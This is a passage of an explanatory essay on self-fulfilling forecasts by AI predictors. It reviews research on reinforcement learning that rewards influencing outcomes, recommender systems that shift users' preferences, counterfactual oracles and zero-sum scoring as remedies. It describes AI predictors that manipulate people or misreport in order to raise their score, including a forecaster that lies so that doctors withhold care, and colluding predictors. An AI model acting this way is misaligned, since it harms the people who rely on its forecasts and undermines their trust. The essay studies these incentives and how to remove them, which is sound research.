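Maxwell gives another reason to doubt that a predictor would search for self-fulfilling forecasts. When it starts a forecast, it doesn't know what it will announce, so it can't use the announcement as an input. If it tried to simulate itself in full, the simulation would need a simulation of its own, and so on without end. Maxwell compares the predictor with a stock analyst who believes a company is overvalued, realises that publishing this view would lower the price, and looks for a column that will remain true after readers react to it. Maxwell argues that someone would have to add this ability to a basic predictor.

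Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that training favours simple models. A predictor that has to represent itself as part of the world would otherwise store its prediction process twice, once to run it and once to describe it. Using one copy for both is simpler, and would amount to recognising itself. Maxwell answered that having the machinery is different from recognising it as one's own. Neither had evidence from a trained model. The question matters less than it seems to, because a predictor can produce self-fulfilling forecasts without recognising itself.

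A commenter called Bunthut won the prize Maxwell had offered for an explanation of what could go wrong. Suppose a predictor has a crude belief about the metal box on the user's desk, which is in fact the predictor itself. It believes that the box always makes whichever self-fulfilling forecast leads to the most paperclips. The user asks how likely their digital records are to survive for a century. The answer depends on how much effort the user puts into protecting the records, which in turn depends on the box's forecast. A low forecast would lead the user to switch to paper, which needs paperclips. The predictor therefore concludes that the box will give the lowest self-fulfilling probability. Since that forecast would make itself accurate, it is the correct answer, and the predictor gives it. The predictor's belief about the box has led it to act as the belief describes, although it was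 never rewarded for paperclips.

In a follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, Maxwell describes other routes to self-fulfilling predictions. In the simplest, users keep asking the same question and the predictor learns its previous answer each time. It then takes the reaction to that answer into account, and its answers can settle on a self-fulfilling one. This is the same process as in the bank example, except that the predictor isn't retrained. Two predictors that know nothing about themselves can also reach self-fulfilling forecasts if each learns what the other has forecast.

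Another route begins with a predictor that believes some forecaster, possibly itself, is always right. Suppose it composes many possible stories about the future and discards the implausible ones. It will discard stories in which the trusted forecaster is wrong, which leaves the self-fulfilling forecasts. Although Maxwell doesn't discuss it, this process could also favour predictable outcomes. If one announcement comes true 99% of the time and another 60% of the time, and the two start out equally likely, discarding the failures leaves the more reliable one favoured 99 to 60. This mild bias comes from the belief that the forecaster is never wrong, not from the score.

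### Can the predictor and its users drift together?

Abram Demski, whose parable had prompted Maxwell's post, argued in the comments that a predictor and its user can together make the user's behaviour more predictable, even though no part of the system is searching for predictable behaviour. He imagined someone who often asks the predictor what they will do next, and tends to do what it predicts if they can see how. At first, the predictor describes the person's ordinary habits. Hearing the description makes the person slightly more regular, so the predictor learns and then predicts a more regular pattern. The forecasts that work best as suggestions come true most often, so the predictor learns them best.

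Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, gave a simple model of how this might happen. On each round, the predictor announces outcome A or B at random according to its current probabilities. If it announces A, then A happens 99% of the time and B happens 1% of the time. If it announces B, then B always happens. The predictor does not model its influence on the outcome and treats A as having a fixed probability, which it estimates from past rounds. Because announcing A sometimes leads to B but announcing B never leads to A, in the long run the predictor announces only B, the more reliable of the two.

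The model has a single resting point, so this only appears to contradict the claim that ordinary training has no preference for predictable outcomes. If p is the probability that the predictor announces A, the actual probability of A is 0.99p, and only p = 0 is self-fulfilling. If announcements of B fail 2% of the time, while announcements of A still fail 1% of the time, the predictor settles on announcing A two-thirds of the time, whereas a score-maximiser would always announce A. If both fail 1% of the time, the predictor settles on an even split. Training therefore pulls the predictor towards outcomes that are less likely to fail once announced, but this pull is weaker than an incentive to maximise the score.

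The pull can also be extremely slow. In Kosoy's original version, the predictor gives equal weight to its whole history, so it changes less and less as the record grows. On average, its probability of announcing A halves only each time the number of rounds grows by a factor of about 10³⁰. A predictor that used only the latest batch of outcomes would halve that probability about every 69 rounds, if the batches were large. Whether the pull matters in practice therefore depends on how quickly developers reduce the influence of old data on a model, and on how often people do something other than what the model announced.

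### Losing variety without any incentive

A related effect, called model collapse, occurs when a generative model trains repeatedly on its own text or images. The output loses variety over successive rounds, and rare material disappears first. This can resemble a predictor making its world more predictable, but it doesn't require a score that rewards predictability or any human reaction.

In the simplest version, a model produces A with probability p and B otherwise. The developer draws n outputs from the model and uses the share that are A as the new p. Sampling error moves p up or down, but the average change is zero. The variety of the output, measured by p(1 − p), is multiplied by 1 − 1/n on average in each round. With 100 outputs per round, its average halves after about 69 rounds. Eventually a round contains only A or only B, and the model can never produce the other again.

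With a larger vocabulary, rare words disappear first. A word that makes up one in a thousand words of a model's output has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000 words, and a model fitted to that sample's word counts would never produce it again.

In the notation of the bank run, f(p) = p because the model trains on its own output. Every forecast is self-fulfilling, so the correction term is zero everywhere and only chance moves the model. The same would be true of a live predictor whose readers did exactly what it announced, and its forecasts could also drift to certainty under ordinary training.

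This process differs from an incentive in two ways. First, a model that starts with a 60% chance of producing A ends up producing only A in 60% of repeated experiments and only B in the other 40%, and there is no reason to expect those proportions from a score-maximiser. Second, the collapse slows as samples get larger, whereas a reward for predictability would not weaken. With 10,000 outputs per round, variety takes about 6,900 rounds to halve. In this simple setup, developers can stop the collapse by including a fixed share of data that the model did not produce in every round, which keeps pulling p back towards the frequency in that data.

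## Which kinds of training could bring the preference back?

Ordinary gradient training calculates each update with the observed outcome held fixed, so it doesn't reward a forecast for causing that outcome. Other methods try out forecasts, or whole predictors, and keep those that score well. If a question is still open, a forecast can change the outcome and therefore its own score. A method that learns from the size of the score can then reward influence, even if nobody intends it to.

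### Reinforcement learning on live outcomes

Suppose the newspaper trains its AI with a policy-gradient method, a common form of reinforcement learning. The AI has a policy, which gives the probability of announcing each possible forecast. The AI draws a forecast from the policy, the newspaper publishes it, and the depositors react. The update then makes that forecast more likely in future if its score was above average, and less likely if it was below. A high-scoring forecast becomes more likely whether it scored well because it was well informed or because it started a panic.

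On average, the updates raise

J = Σ π(p) · S(p, f(p)),

where π(p) is the probability of announcing p and the sum runs over all possible announcements. Because f appears inside the score, the updates include the influence term that ordinary gradient training leaves out.

Suppose the policy can announce only three probabilities of a run and starts out equally likely to announce each. Under the quadratic rule, the average score is 0.844, and the three forecasts compare with it as follows:

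| Announced probability of a run | Actual probability | Expected score | Difference from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 | −0.024 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 | −0.024 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 | +0.048 |

The updates therefore favour the 100% forecast over both accurate ones. In the usual set-up, the program stores one number for each forecast it can announce and converts these numbers into probabilities. With a step size of 1, about 150 average updates raise the chance of announcing 100% from one-third to 90%. Ordinary gradient training would instead lower a forecast of 100% until it reached 90%.

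Real updates use single outcomes, which makes small differences in average score hard to detect. Announcing 100% earns 1 point if there is a run and loses 1 point if there isn't. The newspaper would need about 335 outcomes for each forecast to separate the average scores of the 100% and 90% forecasts by two standard errors, but only about 12 for each to separate those of the 10% and 60% forecasts. A predictor trained with reinforcement learning would probably learn to avoid the least predictable outcome long before it learned to exaggerate.

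The result also depends on which forecasts the policy tries. A policy that only announces probabilities close to 10% is never scored on a forecast that causes a panic, so it would drift down to about 3%, the best reassuring forecast, and stay there. A policy that explores the whole range could learn that announcing 100% scores best, but only by publishing alarming forecasts and causing some bank runs.

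### Learned values and competing predictors

Some reinforcement learning methods learn a value function, which estimates the expected score of each announcement, and then choose the announcement with the highest estimate. If the program averages the scores that followed each announcement, its estimates will eventually match the expected scores, and it will choose 100%. The value function doesn't need a model of how depositors behave, because the averages already reflect their behaviour.

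A value function can also include later scores, each multiplied by a discount factor between 0 and 1. A factor of 0 is meant to make the training myopic. With a higher factor, an answer that makes later questions easier gets credit for the resulting gains in score, which can be large when a predictor answers many questions.

Developers can also reward influence when they choose between predictors, even if they train each one by ordinary gradient descent. Suppose a company runs a copy of its predictor in each of 20 countries and replaces the worst performers every year with copies of the best. The typical event has a 10% chance of happening in one country and a 40% chance in another. The expected quadratic scores are 0.82 and 0.52, so after 50 questions the copy in the first country will almost certainly have the better record. If its forecasts helped make that country predictable, the company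 will spread the same way of forecasting to other countries.

If the company tested every copy on the same settled questions, no copy could raise its score by influencing events. The problem arises when each copy is scored on events it has affected. Searches over hyperparameters (settings such as the step size) carry the same risk if developers compare the settings by live results. However, such a search has less control over what a predictor announces than one that copies whole predictors.

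### Experiments with hidden incentives

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested several of these kinds of training in deliberately simple environments. They call an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as though it were absent. They asked whether changing the learning algorithm could make a learner act on a hidden incentive, even if the scoring rule stayed the same.

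In the first test, a predictor repeatedly forecasts two random numbers and is penalised by squared error. Both numbers average 0, so the best forecast of each is 0. However, forecasting more than 0.5 for the second number removes all the variance from the first number in the next round. A forecast just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current round's expected penalty, so this sacrifice is worthwhile if the first number's variance is greater than 0.25. A predictor fails the test to the extent that it makes the sacrifice.

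In the second test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the agent's reward by half a point in the present round and lowers it by a full point in the next. An agent that learns only from its present reward should defect, and it passes the test if it defects.

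Plain gradient descent passed the first test. REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, passed the second with a discount factor of 0. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, in which many learners train side by side. At regular intervals, this method replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly changes the learning rates. With large populations, the learners often failed both tests, although neither the score nor the basic learning algorithm had changed. Shorter intervals also led to more failures.

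Krueger and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is that the copying step selects learners over more than one round, so it can favour those that benefit from their own earlier sacrifices. The other is that cooperation correlates with higher reward, because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, which raises its present reward. The second explanation could account for failures even when the program compared learners after every round. To test the first, the researchers replaced the copying step with a second layer of REINFORCE that maximised total reward over each interval. That version learned to cooperate only when the interval was longer than one round.

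The correlation can also distort a value function. Q-learning, a standard method for learning values, failed the second test in 10 of 30 runs with a discount factor of 0 and no population. In the failed runs that the paper plots in detail, the agent went on cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. A discount factor of 0 therefore doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour. But the failures required a special starting point, in which the experimenters gave the agent one artificial memory of defecting and counted its previous move as cooperation. Without such a start, the agent always learned to defect.

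The researchers also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round. If a learner makes a sacrifice, the benefit goes to whichever learner arrives next. This reduced failures to nearly the level of the plain algorithms, although learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time in one setting with a small population and very short intervals.

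These tests cover forecasts or actions that make a later round easier. None includes a forecast that changes its own outcome, as in the bank run. For that case, the argument that reinforcement learning rewards influence is based on the mathematics of the update.

### Do recommender systems make their users more predictable?

A recommender system chooses which articles, videos or products to show people. It can predict their clicks more accurately either by learning what they like or by changing it. Krueger and colleagues simulated such a system, a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network predicted which type of article a user would click and used that prediction to choose the top article. Showing an article increased that type of user's interest in the topic, and users who liked the top article became more likely to return.

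The researchers trained 20 networks at a time by gradient descent. In half of the experiments, they also replaced the least accurate networks with copies of the most accurate every ten steps. Over 20 trials, this selection improved accuracy sooner, made users' interests change faster and further, and made the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. Selection increased the changes only among networks that were more than 60% accurate, and reduced them among less accurate networks. Context swapping did not help here.

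In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) rewarded a simulated recommender for engagement, measured by how well the items users chose matched their preferences at the time. Users gradually adopted preferences that they expected the recommender to satisfy. The researchers made users with some preferences choose less randomly than others, so the recommender could earn more engagement from those users. They then compared a myopic recommender with one trained by reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement.

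The long-term recommender moved users far from their original preferences and concentrated them in one region. The myopic recommender had a similar but much weaker effect. To measure the change, Carroll and colleagues also judged the chosen items by the preferences that users started with, and by the preferences they would have developed if they had seen random recommendations:

| Recommender | Engagement under current preferences | Under original preferences | Under preferences after random recommendations |
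|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, also rewarded on the other two measures | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got 31% more engagement than the myopic one, but its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by the users' original preferences. Adding the other two measures to its reward largely corrected this but lost some of the engagement.

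The two simulations show that trained systems can exploit an opportunity to change people, but the researchers built that opportunity into both. Krueger and colleagues specified that each article shown would change its readers, and Carroll and colleagues that some preferences would make users less random. Neither experiment measured whether real recommender systems make real people more predictable. Carroll and colleagues state that nobody had measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice. They also rewarded their system for engagement, which need not favour predictable people if unpredictable ones click more.

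### How developers train language-model forecasters

Recent language-model forecasters learn by reinforcement, but mostly from questions whose answers already exist. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model this way, using the negative Brier score as the reward. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), so this reward ranks forecasts exactly as the quadratic rule does. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, used the same kind of reward for a model that searches the web for evidence.

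*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that is an exception. Every evening the system collects questions about the next day, and the model searches for information and makes forecasts. The following evening the system looks up the answers, calculates the rewards and updates the model. The paper compares it with two other recent systems, one by Jeen and colleagues and one by the company UniPat AI.

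| Training | Questions | Reward | Could influence on the outcome earn credit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues | 110,000 settled questions from the betting site Polymarket | Brier score | No |
| Jeen and colleagues | About 10,000 settled questions | Brier score | No |
| Afifi and colleagues | More than 2,100 settled Polymarket questions | Brier score | No |
| UniPat AI's Echo | Open questions | Marks for the reasoning | Not directly, because the outcome does not set the reward |
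| Han and colleagues | 500 open questions a day for 8 days | Brier score | Only if people see and act on the forecasts |

Predictions can't change the outcomes of questions that are already settled, so even a policy-gradient method has no influence to reward. Afifi and colleagues also block information published after each question's cutoff date to keep the model from looking up the answer.

*FutureWorld* trains models on how their forecasts turn out, but the forecasts had little chance of affecting anything. The system stored them until the answers arrived, and one typical question was about the next day's highest temperature in Dallas. Han and colleagues trained three models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters, and accuracy and calibration generally improved in all three over the eight days. Better forecasting is the obvious explanation. The paper's discussion of limitations covers access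 to betting odds and answers that arrive late, but not forecasts that change outcomes.

That problem could become important if a similar system published its forecasts. A separate *FutureWorld* benchmark, which tests models but doesn't train them, includes a question about which words Google will say during its next earnings call. A speaker who saw a published forecast could easily say or avoid a word.

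Even then, the details of the reinforcement learning would matter. Han et al. and Afifi et al. both use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which draws several answers to the same question and rewards each one by how it compares with the others. In *FutureWorld*, the model makes four attempts at each question, and all four are scored against the same outcome.

Suppose the newspaper used this method with two forecasts, 10% and 60%, published one of them at random, and graded both on what happened. The expected quadratic scores would be:

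| Published forecast | Score of the 10% forecast | Score of the 60% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| 60% | 0.02 | 0.52 |

The published forecast beats its rival by 0.50 in both cases, so the more predictable outcome has no advantage. Publishing 10% makes the bank's future easier to predict, but that also raises the rival forecast's score. Under the same comparison, 90% scores higher than 100%, whichever of the two the newspaper publishes. In this example, comparing answers on a shared outcome therefore removes the incentives that a simpler policy-gradient method would create.

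However, the standard version of GRPO also divides the differences by the spread of scores in the group. When the group contains only two different forecasts, training then depends on how often each forecast scores better, not by how much. The 10% forecast is closer to the outcome 90% of the time when the newspaper publishes it, and 40% of the time when the newspaper publishes 60%. It scores better in 65% of the comparisons overall, so training would move the policy towards it. Dividing by the spread can therefore bring back some of the preference for predictable outcomes.

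*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, also describes training that rewards forecasts for matching market prices. Prices provide feedback much sooner than outcomes do, but the survey warns that prices can reflect herding and traders' mistakes. Prices may also be easier to influence than outcomes, because a published forecast can move a price without changing the event. If traders copied the forecast completely, every forecast would match the price and the reward would carry no information about the event.

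### Grading a forecast by the next forecast

Outcomes can take months or years to arrive, so it is tempting to grade forecasts sooner. In *Recursive forecasting* (2026), a proposal from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Arun suggests grading them against the model's own later forecasts. The proposal is meant for a model that tries to earn reward but only considers reward it will receive soon. Such a model may forecast a distant event with an answer that merely looks impressive to whoever grades it first.

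Suppose a developer wants a forecast in August of an election in November. In August, the model predicts the answer it will give in September. In September, it predicts the answer it will give in October, and in October it predicts the election result. The next month's answer determines the August and September rewards, and the election result determines the October reward. If each forecast is as accurate as possible, the best answer in August is an honest forecast of the election.

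This chain ends with the real result, so it is not circular in itself. Without that result, the model could give any number without penalty, as long as it kept repeating it. The chain becomes circular if an early forecast affects later ones, either because the model receives its earlier answer as input and stays close to it or because people act on the forecast and change the election.

Grading the August forecast against the September forecast can also reward the August forecaster for making the September forecast more predictable, even if the election remains just as uncertain. An ordinary forecast of the election would not create this incentive. It arises because the expected squared-error penalty includes the variance of whatever the forecast is graded against. Suppose the honest August forecast is 60%, and a September poll will move it to either 40% or 80% with equal probability. The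 expected penalty in August is 0.04. If an August forecast of 60% led the pollster to cancel the poll, the September forecast would stay at 60% and the penalty would fall to 0, but the uncertainty about the election would only move to a later step.

Arun compares the proposal with temporal-difference learning, a reinforcement learning method that updates one estimate towards a later estimate. If V(s) is the value now, V(s′) the value at the next step, r the immediate reward, γ the discount factor and α the step size, the update is

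V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

In the election example, r is 0 until the result arrives and γ is 1, so each update moves the earlier forecast towards the later one. The update treats the later forecast as a fixed target. It would give no credit for influencing that target if it were used only to correct forecasts, just as ordinary gradient training gives no credit for influencing an outcome.

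Arun suggests explaining the grading scheme to a model that already pursues reward, so that it has a reason to forecast accurately even before further training. The proposal therefore assumes the fourth step of the argument, that a predictor chooses its forecast by the score it will earn. Such a model also has a reason to use any influence it has over the next forecast.

Arun accepts that self-fulfilling forecasts are a risk and gives an example in which several AI companies ask the system whether their competitors will keep to cautious release schedules for new models. The system forecasts that most will speed up. Each company then speeds up to avoid falling behind, which makes the forecast come true. Arun notes that any forecasting method can have this problem, but that it may become much harder to manage if the AI also acts in the world between forecasts.

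A consistent bias can build up along the chain. If each forecast is two points too optimistic about the next step, the August forecast is six points too high. Training on the differences between forecasts would tend to correct this. Arun also considers whether a model might collude with its later versions to make reward easier to earn, but is unsure how serious this would be, since repeated answers to one question usually give the model little control over the world. The post is a proposal and reports no experiments.

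### Could a predictor learn the strategy without a reward for it?

A predictor trained only on settled questions might still prefer predictable outcomes when people start to read its forecasts. An honest reporter and a score-maximiser do equally well on every settled question, so training on those questions doesn't favour either one. This is the same underspecification problem as before.

Hudson and Treutlein give an example of how the score-maximiser and the honest reporter could later differ. Suppose that announcing a forecast of 80% would make the event's probability 80%, and announcing 30% would make it 30%. The expected quadratic scores are 0.68 and 0.58, so the score-maximiser announces 80%. The honest reporter has no preference between the two forecasts and needs some other way to choose.

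They also argue that a training process that favours simpler solutions should produce the honest reporter. Both kinds of predictor must estimate the probabilities, but the score-maximiser must also work out which announcement would score best, and this extra calculation doesn't improve its score during training. The argument is reasonable, but its strength depends on how much complexity the calculation adds. For a general-purpose model that already plans ahead in other tasks, it might add very little.

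A similar ambiguity affects predictors that can act after making a forecast. Hudson and Treutlein distinguish a predictor that maximises its expected accuracy when it answers from one that maximises its accuracy once the result is known. The second has an incentive to make its earlier forecast come true if it can. Predictors can't change past outcomes, so training on historical records can't distinguish the two. The distinction matters more for language-model agents, which may be able to place orders or send alerts as well as make forecasts.

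A capable model could also work out the strategy without being rewarded for it. It may have read about bank runs and scoring rules, and combining the two takes only a little reasoning. But knowing that a forecast can cause a panic doesn't give the model a reason to cause one. It would also have to choose its forecasts by their expected score, and training on settled questions doesn't push it to do that when honest reporting scores equally well.

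Further training on live outcomes would correct only some of the resulting behaviour. In the earlier example where announcing 80% led to an actual probability of 68%, ordinary gradient updates would lower the forecast to the self-fulfilling 60%. But if a score-maximiser chose the bank's 10% forecast over its 60% forecast because 10% scores better, the forecast would be accurate and the average update would be zero. So if the preference arose for another reason, training that never rewarded it could still leave it in place.

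The argument that training creates no pressure to make the world more predictable is strongest for a model that has only learned to match its forecasts to settled outcomes. It is weaker for a model that has also learned through reinforcement to pursue rewards in many other tasks, because that model may do the same when it forecasts. Whether this happens is an empirical question. In August 2026, Xu and colleagues wrote that existing evaluations "do not yet establish reflexive effects", which are effects of forecasts on the outcomes they predict. Some of those evaluations simulate trading on historical data, where a forecast can't change what happened, and results from live markets were still pending.

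## Can the incentive be removed while keeping useful forecasts?

If a predictor gains nothing by influencing outcomes, it matters less whether training has taught it to chase its score. Exponential scoring rules don't remove the incentive, because they make forecasts more accurate but still reward some outcomes more than others. Designers can instead change what they score, by scoring only forecasts that nobody reads, scoring predictors against each other, or asking predictors what would happen under each of several conditions.

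### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe how to train a counterfactual oracle, the design that forecasts what would happen if nobody saw its answer:

1. The predictor makes its forecast.
2. A lottery decides whether to hide the forecast. The chance of hiding it is small, perhaps 1 in 100.
3. If the lottery hides the forecast, nobody ever reads it. An automated system waits for the outcome and scores the predictor.
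4. Otherwise, the predictor gets a score of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the forecast.

Suppose a bank run has a 20% chance of happening when a newspaper prints no forecast. If the newspaper's AI were scored on printed forecasts, it could earn the highest quadratic score by forecasting 100% and starting a panic. If it is scored only when its forecast is not printed, its best forecast is 20%, which has an expected score of 0.68, compared with −0.60 for 100%. As *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) points out, the predictor then never has the incentive and the means to influence the world at the same time.

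This design addresses the underspecification problem of training on historical records because the lottery takes place after the forecast. A predictor that exaggerates for its readers also exaggerates in the forecasts that end up hidden, and loses points for it. Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019) stresses that this works only if the predictor can't guess which forecasts the lottery will hide. If the newspaper hid only its forecasts about small banks, the AI might learn to be honest only about small banks. Dai also warns that training might still produce a system with a goal the designer didn't intend.

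Hidden forecasts help nobody, which is a serious drawback when the forecast is a warning. In the earlier flood example, a town that hears no warning has a 90% chance of flooding, but a forecast of 90% prompts enough work on the defences to lower the chance to 18%. Hiding 1 warning in 100 would therefore cause, on average, 0.72 extra floods for every 100 threatened towns. Training is also slow, because at that rate the developer needs about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 training outcomes.

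*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a version in which the lottery hides forecasts only inside the AI's planning model. People then receive every warning, but because no forecast actually goes unread, they have no real cases for checking the model's predictions of what happens when people don't see a forecast.

### A correct forecast of a different world

The flood forecast of 90% is correct if the town never hears it, but 72 points too high if it does. This is an advantage in a warning, because people want forecasts of danger to be self-defeating, as *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* notes. A forecast of 90% also gives the town a better reason to act than the self-fulfilling forecast of 50%. But someone deciding whether to buy a house there needs to know the risk after the town has responded, which the counterfactual oracle doesn't forecast.

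Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this gap with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Without a published forecast, the companies earned between 0 and 25. With one, each company earned 70% of its original profit plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6, and only a forecast of 10.5 would have come true. During training, the squared error fell to zero for unpublished forecasts but not for published ones. If the questions cover all the companies equally, the formula implies an average squared error of about 19 for published forecasts, even when the network predicts the original profits perfectly.

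The design also restricts the questions people can ask. A forecast of whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests the treatment even when the lottery hides the forecast. Otherwise the automated system has no outcome to score the forecast against.

People can also undo the hiding by asking again. Suppose the lottery hides the first answer, and the newspaper then asks a second copy of the AI the same question, possibly reworded, and prints its answer. The printed answer influences the depositors, and the first copy's score depends on what they do. The first copy therefore scores best by forecasting what happens when people read the second copy's answer. For this reason, Armstrong and O'Rourke rule out asking a second oracle the same question after the first oracle's answer has been hidden.

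Separate organisations could cause the same problem by accident. A commenter on Dai's post imagines several groups that each run a counterfactual oracle with its own lottery. When one group hides its forecast, the others' forecasts are usually still public, so each oracle learns from outcomes that the others have influenced. Suppose two newspapers each hide 1 forecast in 100, and depositors respond to one printed forecast as they would to two matching ones. If the chance of a run is 20% when neither newspaper prints a forecast, both can still settle on a forecast of about 88%, which keeps a panic going, because both forecasts are hidden together only once in 10,000 questions. A shared lottery would solve this, but the newspapers would have to agree to use one.

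### Why rivals gain nothing from a predictable world

Zero-sum scoring lets people read every forecast. Each predictor receives its own accuracy score minus the average score of its rivals. With two predictors, the first one's score is

s(p₁, q) − s(p₂, q),

where p₁ and p₂ are the forecasts, q is the actual probability and s is an ordinary symmetric, strictly proper rule. If both predictors correctly forecast a 60% chance of a bank run, each scores 0.52 − 0.52 = 0. If they both move to the bank's more predictable 90% forecast, each scores 0.82 − 0.82, which is also 0.

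A predictor can still gain by making its rival wrong. Suppose the newspaper prints the average of the two forecasts and one predictor announces 90%. If the other announces 0%, the newspaper prints 45%, and the actual probability becomes 41.5%. The second predictor is slightly closer and wins by 0.13 points.

In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2025) avoids this problem by asking for a conditional forecast for each action a decision-maker might take. In one example, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of death without extra care and a 20% chance with it. No single forecast can be right, because a forecast of 70% or less leads to a 90% risk and a higher one leads to a 20% risk. The forecast that maximises the score is exactly 70%, so these patients don't get the extra care.

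With conditional forecasts, the predictor can correctly announce a death rate of 90% without extra care and 20% with it. But a predictor scored on its own would gain by lying. If it is honest, the doctors give the extra care and it earns an expected quadratic score of 0.68. If it claims that 95% of patients die even with extra care, the doctors withhold the care. The predictor then earns an expected 0.82 for its correct forecast of 90%, and its false forecast is never tested because no patient receives the extra care.

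Now suppose that two predictors compete, and that the doctors believe the more favourable forecast for each action. Both predictors correctly forecast 90% without extra care, so only their forecasts with extra care can differ:

| First predictor's forecast with care | Second predictor's forecast with care | Doctors' decision | First predictor's relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | Give care | 0 |
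| 95% | 20% | Give care | −1.125 |
| 20% | 95% | Give care | +1.125 |
| 95% | 95% | Withhold care | 0 |

A predictor that lies while its rival is honest loses points because the rival persuades the doctors to give the extra care, and the outcome then shows that the lying prediction was false. If both lie, either can gain 1.125 points by switching to the truth. A predictor that falsely claimed only 5% of patients die without extra care would persuade the doctors to withhold it, but would lose to an honest rival by 1.445 points.

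Hudson's main theorem applies to any finite list of actions and two or more predictors. An equilibrium is a set of forecasts where no predictor can gain by changing only its own. The theorem shows that in every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the action they would prefer if they knew the truth, and every predictor is honest about that action. Another theorem shows that only zero-sum rules of this kind can give such a guarantee without favouring particular outcomes.

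The main theorem makes four important assumptions:

- Every predictor knows the true probabilities for every action.
- Each predictor maximises its own relative score and takes the other forecasts as given.
- The decision-maker sticks to a suitable rule, such as believing the most favourable forecast for each action.
- The list of actions covers every way in which the forecasts can affect the outcome.

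The last assumption can fail in everyday decisions. In Hudson's example, a diner asks for forecasts about restaurants but not about dishes. A predictor could still influence the choice of dish, for instance by forecasting a disappointing meal so that the diner orders something cheap. The diner could instead list every dish as an option. Hudson shows how to search long lists by repeatedly comparing one half with the other, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,024 options.

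### Collusion and unequal knowledge

The predictors can't raise their total score by colluding, because their relative scores always add up to zero. But in the last row of the table, joint lying doesn't lower their scores either. Two copies that always reason alike might never defect. If some other part of their training had given them a preference for withholding care, relative scoring would not correct it.

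Some alliances between predictors can help the decision-maker. If the decision-maker averages three or more forecasts, a single honest predictor may be unable to get a good action chosen when the others undervalue it. Hudson notes that if one predictor's dishonesty would prevent the best action, the others can profit by working together to get it chosen.

Unequal knowledge causes a more serious problem, because a predictor gains when the decision-maker chooses an action whose effects the predictor knows better than its rival does. Suppose that treatment A saves 50% of patients and treatment B saves 40%. Both predictors know the truth about A, but the second wrongly thinks that B saves only 10%. If the first predictor is honest, the doctors choose A, and both predictors score zero because their forecasts for A are the same. If the first predictor instead announces 51% for B, the doctors choose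 B, and 10 more patients in every 100 die. The first predictor's forecast is wrong by 11 percentage points and the second's by 30, so the first wins by about 0.16.

A subsidy can create a similar incentive. Human experts might want a subsidy, since zero-sum scoring pays them nothing on average. A comment on Hudson's earlier post *Conditional Prediction with Zero-Sum Training Solves Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* considers a subsidy that rewards predictors for improving on a starting forecast. The predictors would then prefer actions for which the starting forecast was especially poor.

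### Unlearning manipulation in a toy environment

Hudson tested zero-sum scoring on small neural networks. Each network received eight numbers describing a situation and forecast the chances of eight outcomes under each of eight actions. A separate, randomly generated network set the true probabilities. A simulated decision-maker usually chose the actions with the best forecasts but sometimes chose others. Hudson included the influence term that ordinary gradient training leaves out, so networks trained without zero-sum scoring had an incentive to manipulate the decision-maker's choice.

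These networks became the most accurate about the actions the decision-maker chose. Their average accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Under zero-sum scoring, accuracy improved on both measures and the decision-maker's results kept improving. The differences between the two approaches were statistically significant.

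Hudson tried zero-sum scoring in two ways. One compared a network with an identical copy, and the other compared two slightly different forecasts from the same network, made by randomly switching off some of its units. Both prevented manipulation about equally well.

A second experiment started with networks that had already learned to manipulate. Removing the influence term from training reduced the manipulation, and so did competition with an identical copy, which produces almost the same updates as removing the term. Competition between slightly different forecasts reduced manipulation faster and further than removing the influence term, and the difference was statistically significant. It also had an advantage over competition with an identical copy, but that difference was not statistically significant.

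Hudson tentatively suggests that a slightly more accurate forecast gives the network an incentive to get the corresponding action chosen, which helps training escape when it is stuck. The same incentive harmed patients in the example of unequal knowledge. Both forecasts in the experiment came from one network and differed only slightly, so it provides little evidence about rival predictors with very different information.

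The simulated decision-maker also made manipulation easier to correct, because every action had some chance of exposing a false forecast. Hudson got similar results when the decision-maker chose only among the better half of the actions, but did not test the scoring on real-world data.

### Conditioning on whatever the forecast changes

Hudson's actions are examples of what Boeken and colleagues call separating variables. A variable separates a forecast from an outcome if the forecast can affect the outcome only through that variable, so the forecast has no further effect once the variable's value is fixed.

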